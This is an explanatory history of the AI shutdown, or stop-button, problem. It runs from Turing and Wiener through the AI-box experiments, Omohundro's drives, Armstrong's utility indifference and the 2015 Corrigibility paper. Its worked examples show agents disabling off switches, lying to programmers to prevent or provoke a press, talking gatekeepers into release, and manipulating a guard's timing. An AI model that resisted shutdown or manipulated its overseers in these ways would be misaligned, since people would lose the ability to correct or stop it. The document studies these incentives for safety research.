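# The history of the AI stop-button problem, from off switches to decision theory

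## What is the stop-button problem?

The stop-button problem is how to build a capable artificial agent that people can reliably switch off, without making the agent useless. Researchers also call it the shutdown problem or the off-switch problem. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a household robot, a chess program, or a language model that browses the web and runs code for its user. Most machines with an off switch don't raise this problem, because nothing they do can prevent a person from using the switch. The problem arises with agents that can take the switch into account when they plan.

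The standard modern statement comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing artificial agents that

1. shut down when someone presses their shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue their goals competently.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a mathematical paper on AI systems that assist people, gives the same three conditions in nearly the same words. The button can be a variable instead of a physical object, and in this paper it takes the value 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "carry on".

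The conditions are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. A brick never interferes with its own off switch, but it isn't useful. An agent that shuts down whenever the button is pressed could still try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley insists on the third condition partly for commercial reasons. If researchers can offer only agents that are easy to stop but not very useful, AI developers may choose to build useful agents that are hard to stop.

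### Why weak systems do not pose it

Thornley's example of a harmless case is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people could shut it down, and no means of stopping them. Whatever goals one ascribes to it, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an imaginary agent called Robot, which has a goal, has the information that people could shut it down, and can interfere with their doing so. Whether Robot shuts down depends on Robot's goals as well. (Words such as "wants" and "knows" are shorthand here. Thornley allows the reader to replace them with "acts as if it wants" and "acts as if it knows", and nothing in the argument changes.)

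*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the problem its first mathematical treatment, makes the same distinction. Programming a simple agent to stop when someone presses a button is easy. It becomes hard once the agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents without a button. Thornley adds that an agent might make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers, or cut off people's access to its power source.

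An AI does not need general intelligence to disable its off switch, however. Researchers have built toy grid worlds in which a very simple program learns to disable its own off switch, because the designers put the means within its reach. An agent's surroundings therefore matter as well as its abilities, and Thornley notes that by 2024 AI companies were already giving their systems web browsers, robot limbs and ways to write to people.

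### The basic incentive

Simple arithmetic shows why an agent might interfere with its off switch. Suppose a robot has one task and scores 10 if it finishes, or 0 if someone switches it off first. The robot estimates a 0.4 chance of being switched off. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 6. If it disables the switch at the outset, which always works but takes effort that lowers its score by 1, it scores 9.

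- Leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

A robot that picks the action with the higher average score disables the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on, because a robot that is off does not finish tasks. The same reasoning applies to other tasks and other numbers. Suppose finishing scores V points, the chance of a switch-off is p, and disabling the switch carries a penalty of c points. Leaving the switch alone then scores (1 − p)V on average and disabling it scores V − c, so the robot disables the switch whenever c is smaller than pV. In the example pV is 4, so the robot would accept any penalty below 4 points.

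Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its shutdown. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which many different final goals produce the same intermediate goal.

A robot that protects its task may not be doing what its designers want, because the 10 points measure the task as they wrote it down. If they reach for the button because they have noticed that they wrote down the wrong task, the robot counts their discovery only as part of the 0.4 risk that it has reason to reduce.

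One simple attempt at a repair is to award the robot points for shutting down, but this can give it a reason to cause the press, which is why the second condition forbids causing the press as well as preventing it. Suppose the designers award 15 points for shutting down after a press. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. If the robot can get someone to press the button by giving up 1 point, doing that is worth 14. Soares and colleagues thought this failure could be very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

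### Utility, expected utility and the four axioms

The robot's calculation applies expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice under uncertainty. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is an expected-utility maximiser.

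The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is better by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, much as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice.

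Why expect an advanced agent to choose in this way? The usual answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other. If it regards each as at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between them.
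- Transitivity: if the agent regards A as at least as good as B, and B as at least as good as C, it regards A as at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the robot, a half-finished task might be exactly as good as an even chance of a finished task or a shutdown.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

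If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This assignment is called a utility function. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent's code contains a table of utilities, only that the agent chooses as if it did.

The engineering question came to involve decision theory because a designer cannot avoid the problem just by declining to program any utilities. If the robot's choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function describes them, and most utility functions bring back the incentive to interfere with the button. The designer can look for an unusual utility function that produces good behaviour around the button, the approach tried in the 2015 paper. The other broad option is to build an agent whose choices violate an axiom, but not every violation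 helps, since Thornley's three theorems extend the difficulty to many agents that do not maximise expected utility.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Much of the later work centers on the completeness axiom. Giving it up requires distinguishing two things people can mean when they say an agent has no preference between two options. Thornley defines both in terms of weak preference, which means regarding one option as at least as good as another. An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

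Slightly improving one of two options shows whether a person is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will choose whichever comes with an extra penny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), uses a harder choice, between a career in the military and a career as a priest. Someone may prefer neither career, and still prefer neither after a small rise in the military salary, even though they clearly prefer the better-paid military post to the same post at the old salary. If they had been indifferent, the rise would have led them to choose the military.

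Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the chooser cannot tell. On that view, completeness still holds. Others think that the comparison is vague or impossible. Still others, including Ruth Chang, think that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

If the robot's designers set the award for shutting down at exactly 10, the same as for finishing the task, the robot is indifferent between the two outcomes. Leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. If the value of the task then rises to 13 and nobody updates the award, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.8 and disabling it is worth 12, so the robot disables it. The good behaviour lasts only while the two values stay close. If the robot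 instead had a wide enough preferential gap between finishing and shutting down, a rise of that size would not make it prefer to disable the switch. It might still do so, because an agent with no preference between two actions may take either.

### Shutdown and corrigibility

Accepting shutdown is one part of a broader disposition called corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' efforts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist them. At a minimum, they write, such a system tolerates and preferably assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage, and it preserves people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

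Soares and colleagues studied shutdown, which they called "a brute form of correction", because it is a simple case of the wider problem that can be stated mathematically. They drew up five requirements for it, but stressed that they did not expect to use these methods to fit real agents with literal buttons. Thornley also focuses on shutdown rather than corrigibility as a whole, and notes that an agent could meet the three conditions at the start of this section and still fail to be corrigible, for instance by resisting changes to its design.

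The meaning of "corrigibility" has shifted since 2015. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the word in what he called the broadest possible sense, closer to actively helping with correction than to not resisting it. Nayebi (2026) stays nearer to the original meaning and describes a system that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray.

Shutdown also differs from alignment, the goal of creating agents that always do what people want. Perfect alignment would solve the shutdown problem too, because the agent would shut down whenever people wanted it to. Thornley turns to the button because alignment has so far proved difficult. Human preferences are complex, and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train today. A working button would be a safeguard if the agent's goals came out wrong.

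### Where the names come from

The word "corrigible" came from a Facebook thread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had asked for help naming an idea that he and his colleagues had been discussing. In May 2014 Robert Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning", from the ordinary sense of "corrigible" as capable of being corrected. Yudkowsky later thought he had coined the term himself, until another forum user found the thread. He then credited Miles with the word, and pointed out that naming a concept is different from inventing it. The 2015 paper uses "Shutdown problem" as a section heading, and most academic writers have kept the term.

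The term "stop button" is also popular largely because of Miles. His 20-minute video *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017), released by the YouTube channel Computerphile on 3 March, explained to a general audience why an off switch for a general AI is hard to build. Boing Boing (2017), a popular blog, shared the video within a week. In an August sequel, Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?* (2017), Miles presented cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which a robot must learn what a person wants while acting on that person's behalf.

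### Turning points

- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argues that most goals give a capable agent reason to preserve itself.
- October 2014: MIRI's *New paper* announces *Corrigibility*, due for a workshop the following January, and describes the problem as "wide-open".
- 2016: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an off switch as a game between a person and a robot, while Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study learning systems that people can safely interrupt.
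- December 2023: the journal *Philosophical Studies* accepts a proposal by Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down.
- June 2024: the same journal publishes Thornley's three theorems.
- 2025: Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between histories in which they shut down at different times.
- June 2026: *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines whether such theorems give reason to fear a catastrophe.
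- October 2026: *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test.

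## How did people think about switching off intelligent machines before 2015?

Until about 2008, writers on controlling intelligent machines mostly considered physical measures, such as cutting the power or sealing the machine off from the world. They worried about whether people would act in time and whether the barriers would hold. Later writers asked what a machine with goals would do about its off switch, and in 2010 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make such a machine indifferent to whether anyone used it.

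### Turning off the power

The mathematician Alan Turing briefly mentioned switching off intelligent machines in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Most of the talk defends the view that a computer with the right program could count as a brain. Near the end, Turing discussed why people dislike that view. He said that a machine might think better than we do, and that even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel humbled as a species. He didn't claim that turning off the power would work or discuss how it might fail. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, and thought the danger from machines was much closer, though still remote.

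Turing also made a point in the talk that is more relevant to the later problem. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine follows its orders, but said that the people who give them don't need to know what the consequences will be, just as a gardener doesn't need to understand germination.

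In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener rejected the assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they built it. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that adjusted how much weight they gave each feature of a position and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

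Wiener then explained why an off switch might not help. A person needs both a way to stop the machine and the information that it is time to stop it. He compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with working muscles can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. If a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

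The switch in Wiener's factory would have worked, and the machine doesn't resist being stopped. The only problem is that people are too slow and badly informed to stop it in time. Wiener therefore argues that they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

Wiener came closer to the modern problem in a passage about slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also subservient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Thornley's three conditions express much the same tension, between pursuing goals competently and giving way. But Wiener supported his claim only with an analogy and didn't explain why a machine would have any reason to dominate.

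The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, hoped that an intelligent machine would itself help people control it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already docile. Good nevertheless thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

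In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also considered machines' motives. He expected that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if people "motivated" them properly. He argued that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain, which some might think motives require. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine that would replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. In this example, a machine's goals already give it a reason to avoid being replaced, and the proposed remedy removes that reason rather than trying to overpower the machine.

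None of these writers posed the shutdown problem in its present form, but later researchers saw some of them as forerunners. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from MIRI, cited Turing's talk and Good's papers as earlier discussions of machine intelligence that might far surpass ours.

### Keeping the machine in a box

If people can't rely on switching a machine off in time, they might instead limit what it can reach while it runs, which researchers now call boxing. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

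Vinge asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner.

Vinge's prisoner gets out because its masters act on its advice. They could ignore everything the machine tells them, but then they would have little reason to run it, so even a box that holds makes the machine less useful. The argument assumes that a fast mind will eventually find advice that frees it, though Vinge himself doubted that speed was enough for every purpose. He wondered whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. His prisoner, however,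 has a human mind, so it already understands how people come to trust advice.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. Thornley gives a similar commercial reason for requiring that a stoppable agent also be useful.

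### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky, who later helped write the 2015 corrigibility paper, often heard the suggestion that programmers could keep an AI in sealed hardware and talk to it through a single channel. He replied that a mind far better than ours could persuade its keepers to release it, and people answered that no words could change their minds. In 2002 he offered to test this with a game in which he played the AI and a doubter played the gatekeeper. They would talk by text in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end.

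In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI trying to persuade a human to let it out. He played Nathan Russell in March with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July with $20 at stake. Both had said beforehand that they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and both let him out.

The players had agreed in advance only on the two-hour minimum and on secrecy. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to repeat it, and said that he had kept to the AI player's rules in both earlier games. The main ones are:

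- The AI player may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer real money, threaten the gatekeeper in real life, or bring in other people.
- The gatekeeper must really decide to release the AI. A trick that makes the gatekeeper type the words by accident doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none, and may drop out of character.
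- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply state that here it is.
- Neither player ever reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky reported the later results in an essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, so he played three more games at higher stakes. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Overall, he won three of the five games.

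Without public transcripts, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper may have accepted an argument about the imaginary AI, decided that letting it out would teach other people a useful lesson, or grown tired of the conversation. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected readers to insist that the same words wouldn't have worked on them. The only hint he has given is that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". A reader of the essay pointed out that he can't have had a method that works on everyone, because he could then have easily found donors for his institute.

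The two losses don't settle much either. The later players had more money at stake, but Yudkowsky also thought they were merely curious, while the first two had sincerely doubted that even a superhuman AI could persuade them. Five games are too few to separate the effect of the money from the difference in the players. Another player, Tuxedage, reported further victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but found several flaws in the rules and wrote amendments.

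Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The first two games count against the claim that no text could persuade a person who had firmly resolved to say no, but they don't show how often a real guard would fail. These players knew that they were talking to a man and risked very little by losing, whereas a real guard might believe that releasing the machine would kill people. On the other hand, the machine might be far more persuasive than any man.

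The same doubt applies to an off switch that a person operates, because anyone who can talk a guard into opening the box might also talk the guard out of pressing the button.

### Why a chess robot would resist

Vinge's prisoner wants to leave the house, as most people would. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper, Omohundro (2008) explained why a machine might resist being switched off even without human motives. His example was a chess-playing robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argued, the robot "will resist being turned off", will try to break into other machines to copy itself, and will acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

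Omohundro chose chess machines as his example in response to another speaker, Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of Omohundro's talk at the conference, he replied that even chess machines could do harm.

Omohundro reasoned that a chess-playing robot has an incentive to avoid being switched off, since it can't play chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to one sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. Adults had been harder to convince, and he recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, to shout at him.

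A similar argument applies to changes in the robot's goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes someone trying to alter the chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. An AI's makers may well want to correct its goals without switching it off, and by Omohundro's reasoning it would have a motive to prevent that too. He allowed that a system might accept a change to its goals if it were convinced that the alternative, such as shutdown, would be worse for its current goals. On this view, a reliable off switch gives people some bargaining power over the machine's goals.

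Some readers think the chess example assumes what it is meant to prove. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space in which it searches. The program compares moves and positions on a board, and "prevent someone from pulling the plug" isn't one of the moves it can consider. More computing power would only make it better at chess.

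The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, for the same reason that Thornley considers MuZero harmless. It counts against Omohundro only if designers keep the search space that small. A robot that plans errands around a building has to search over actions in the building, and some of those could affect the plug. The objector also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space. So the dispute depends on what a machine can represent and do, and Omohundro's "robot" could represent and do much that a chess program can't.

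### From one robot to most goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The instrumental convergence thesis extends the chess robot's incentive to sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals.

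Together, the theses cast doubt on Good's hope of a docile machine. If orthogonality is true, people can't count on a machine to become benevolent or obedient as it becomes more intelligent. If instrumental convergence is true, they can't rely on giving it a harmless goal either, because a machine built to play chess or cure diseases might still have a reason to stay on. According to an explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the second thesis at least makes a superintelligent machine's behaviour slightly more predictable.

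Bostrom qualified both claims with phrases such as "with some caveats" and "a wide range". The strength of the argument depends on how wide that range is and whether an actual system's goal would fall within it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to investigate whether the convergence thesis is true.

Also in 2012, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, about an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. An oracle resembles Vinge's prisoner because it can influence the outside world only through its answers. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

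Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divided control methods into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example through boxing or through tripwires, which are tests that shut the system down automatically if they detect signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Bostrom regarded capability control as at best a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people who plan to use a superintelligent machine can't keep it locked up forever.

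In 2015, Soares and colleagues also preferred shaping a machine's motives to restraining it. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a machine smarter than its makers might get around limits that they think are solid. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating coil.

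### Armstrong's guard with a detonator

In a short technical report, *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) tried to redesign an AI's motives. The report describes an AI whose motivations its makers don't fully understand. They want it to cooperate, but they also want to be able to destroy it if it turns against them, so they put a guard in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to act at the slightest sign of defection.

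An ordinary AI would have reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it defects. Armstrong thought this would be only slightly more difficult for a superintelligent machine than defecting without a guard. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would probably leave them alone if it defected, because a plan that ignores them is simpler and has fewer ways to fail. The guard could then blow it up. Indifference is meant only to keep the detonator working, so the AI could still be disloyal.

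Armstrong wanted a way to make an AI indifferent between being blown up and defecting successfully, even when its utility function, u, is too complicated for people to follow. His method requires only that people can access u and alter or check it. The obvious alternative is to give being blown up the same utility as a successful defection, but that requires knowing how much the AI values defection. Anyone who knew that value and could change it would do better to remove the problem by setting it to zero or minus infinity.

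He did this by tying the explosion to a chance event X, which has two possible results, 1 and 0. If X comes out 1, the charge almost certainly goes off. If X comes out 0, the AI carries on. The definitions use "possible worlds", meaning complete ways in which things might turn out:

- E is a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X.
- E1 contains the worlds in E where X comes out 1, and E0 contains those where it comes out 0.
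- U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of those two groups, with each world weighted by its probability.

Armstrong's corrected utility function, v, equals u in every world where X comes out 0 and in every world where X never takes place. In worlds where X comes out 1,

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

In every world where X = 1, the correction subtracts the average utility of the worlds with X = 1 and adds the average utility of the worlds with X = 0. Suppose that in some history the AI expects a utility of U(E0) = 8 if X = 0 and U(E1) = 0 if X = 1. The correction then adds 8 to the utility of every world where X = 1.

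| Chance that X comes out 1 | Expected utility with u | Expected utility with v |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 |

The AI can also disarm the explosives, which subtracts 1 from its utility and leaves it with 7 whatever the value of X. If the chance of an explosion is 50%, an AI that maximises u disarms them, because leaving them alone has an expected value of 4 under u. An AI that maximises v leaves them alone, because doing so has a value of 8 under v.

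The proof that this always works is short. In the worlds of E0 the functions v and u are the same, so the average of v over E0 is U(E0). In the worlds of E1, v is u plus a fixed amount. The average of u over E1 is U(E1) by definition, so the average of v is

U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

Both groups therefore have the same average. If p is the chance that X comes out 1, the AI's expected utility is p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0), which equals U(E0) for any p.

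Armstrong also had to show that the AI stays indifferent as it learns more. Worlds in E1 and E0 share the same history until X happens, so earlier evidence can rule out all of E but not E1 or E0 alone. The AI therefore remains indifferent until X happens, and in effect plans as though X were certain to come out 0.

Armstrong didn't specify how the guard's detonator connects to X. In one natural arrangement, pressing the detonator starts a random process, and the charge goes off if the process comes out 1, which might happen 99 times out of 100. The AI would then plan as though the detonator never worked.

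### The limits of the proof

The theorem covers only what the AI does before X is determined. Suppose the charge fails one time in ten, and the AI gets a utility of 5 if it survives and 0 if it explodes. U(E1) is then 0.5, and the correction adds 7.5 to both outcomes. The average is still 8. Surviving is now worth 12.5 and exploding 7.5, so the gap is still 5. Once X has come out 1, the AI has as much reason to stop the explosion as it had before the correction. The example works because explosives leave the AI no time to do so.

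Armstrong discussed two practical difficulties. First, people probably can't sort all possible worlds into groups with the same history, and an AI would be much better at it but risky to trust with the job. He thought the correction was simple enough to sit in the program as a separate filter that people might be able to check. Second, the AI might rewrite itself. Armstrong expected an AI with this filter to keep it in any new version of its utility function, unless something gave it a reason not to, such as another agent that had sworn to destroy every AI with the filter, but he warned that he might be wrong. An AI could also keep the filter and defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value it puts on defecting in worlds where X never takes place.

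Armstrong recommended that X be a quantum measurement, such as a detector that registers whether an atom has decayed. One reason is that its odds stay the same whatever anyone does. The other is that if the AI worked out in advance that X couldn't come out 0, the program would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. He thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

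Armstrong's report doesn't work through the case where X is the guard's own decision, but his definitions show that it can go wrong, depending on what counts as the same history. If the history includes everything the guard has seen and thought, the decision may already be almost settled. For a guard who has seen enough to press, the chance of X = 0 is close to zero, and the AI again needs the impossible average.

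If the AI instead groups together all the histories that it can't tell apart, the guard may know things that the AI doesn't, and the AI can exploit the difference. Suppose a risky plan ends well with probability 0.8, for a utility of 10, and badly with probability 0.2, for a utility of −50. If X is a quantum measurement, the proportions of good and bad endings are the same whether X comes out 0 or 1. The AI therefore values the risky plan at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 and chooses a cautious plan that is worth 8 for certain.

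Suppose the AI can arrange for the guard to get early warning of a bad ending, and the guard presses the detonator when the warning comes, too late to prevent the damage. All the bad endings then fall in worlds where X = 1, where the correction cancels their effect on the plan's value. The plan ends well in every world where X = 0, so the AI values it at 10 and prefers it to the cautious plan. The damage is the same, but the AI has gained 12 points by influencing when the guard presses, which the method was supposed to give it no incentive to do.

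If people press a shutdown button whenever they see something wrong, the odds of a press depend on what the AI does. Armstrong and his co-authors had to deal with this when they adapted indifference to the shutdown button in 2015.

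## What did the 2015 Corrigibility paper show, and why did its solutions fail?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could write a utility function that makes an agent shut down when its button is pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Their best candidate adapted Armstrong's 2010 method of indifference. Such an agent won't give up anything to change the odds of a press. But it also won't make any effort to keep its successors under control, and it has a reason to press its own button when things go badly.

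Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the paper with Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They meant the button only as a toy model, and thought it likely that researchers would eventually describe corrigible reasoning in a framework that looks nothing like theirs. But they considered the problem itself so serious that a failure to produce corrigible agents would be sufficient reason to abandon a project.

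### Why they rejected penalties

A designer might subtract points whenever the agent deceives its programmers, blocks the button or builds another agent without one. Soares and colleagues thought this generally unsatisfactory because the agent would still have a reason to deceive. If the programmers have written down the wrong goal and would change it if they noticed, the agent can better achieve that goal if they keep believing it is right. A penalty for deception makes the agent look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of "deception".

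Computer searches do find solutions nobody foresaw. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection) to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

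Soares and colleagues also objected to building an agent that searches for loopholes at all. Even if its programmers feel sure that it will never find one, they have still built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues rejected making the agent uncertain about its own utility function as well.

Penalties can work when designers can list every bad option. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a small grid in which an agent walks to a target and has to cross a tile that may send it a request to shut down. A button elsewhere in the grid disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it detours to push the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger one. Penalizing both refusing and pushing the button would solve the problem in this grid, but in a larger world the designers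 couldn't list every way of preventing a request, and the agent might notice ones they missed.

### Three steps and five requirements

The 2015 model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, which might be ordinary work or an attempt to influence the programmers.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which might be to shut down.

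Two utility functions go into the model. U_N, for normal work, is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals. They don't trust it, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already have a good U_S, and admitted that this is unrealistic. The task is to combine the two into a single function, U, that meets five requirements:

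1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in any other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Thornley's later definition of the shutdown problem covers four of these requirements in three conditions but omits the one about successors. That requirement matters for an agent that can write software or alter its own code, because stopping the agent does little good if it has already started other programs that ignore the button.

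### How large should the reward for shutting down be?

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S gives the agent c points for shutting down after a press and fewer for carrying on. Once the button is pressed, shutting down scores higher whatever the size of c. But c matters a great deal before the press, because the agent can still affect which function will apply.

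Suppose the agent's default action leads to work worth 10, with a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent could instead discourage a press, perhaps by reassuring the programmers with lies, or provoke one by alarming them. Either kind of manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of the work to 9.

| First action | Value of the work if nobody presses | Chance that nobody presses | Expected utility |
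|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Hinder a press | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

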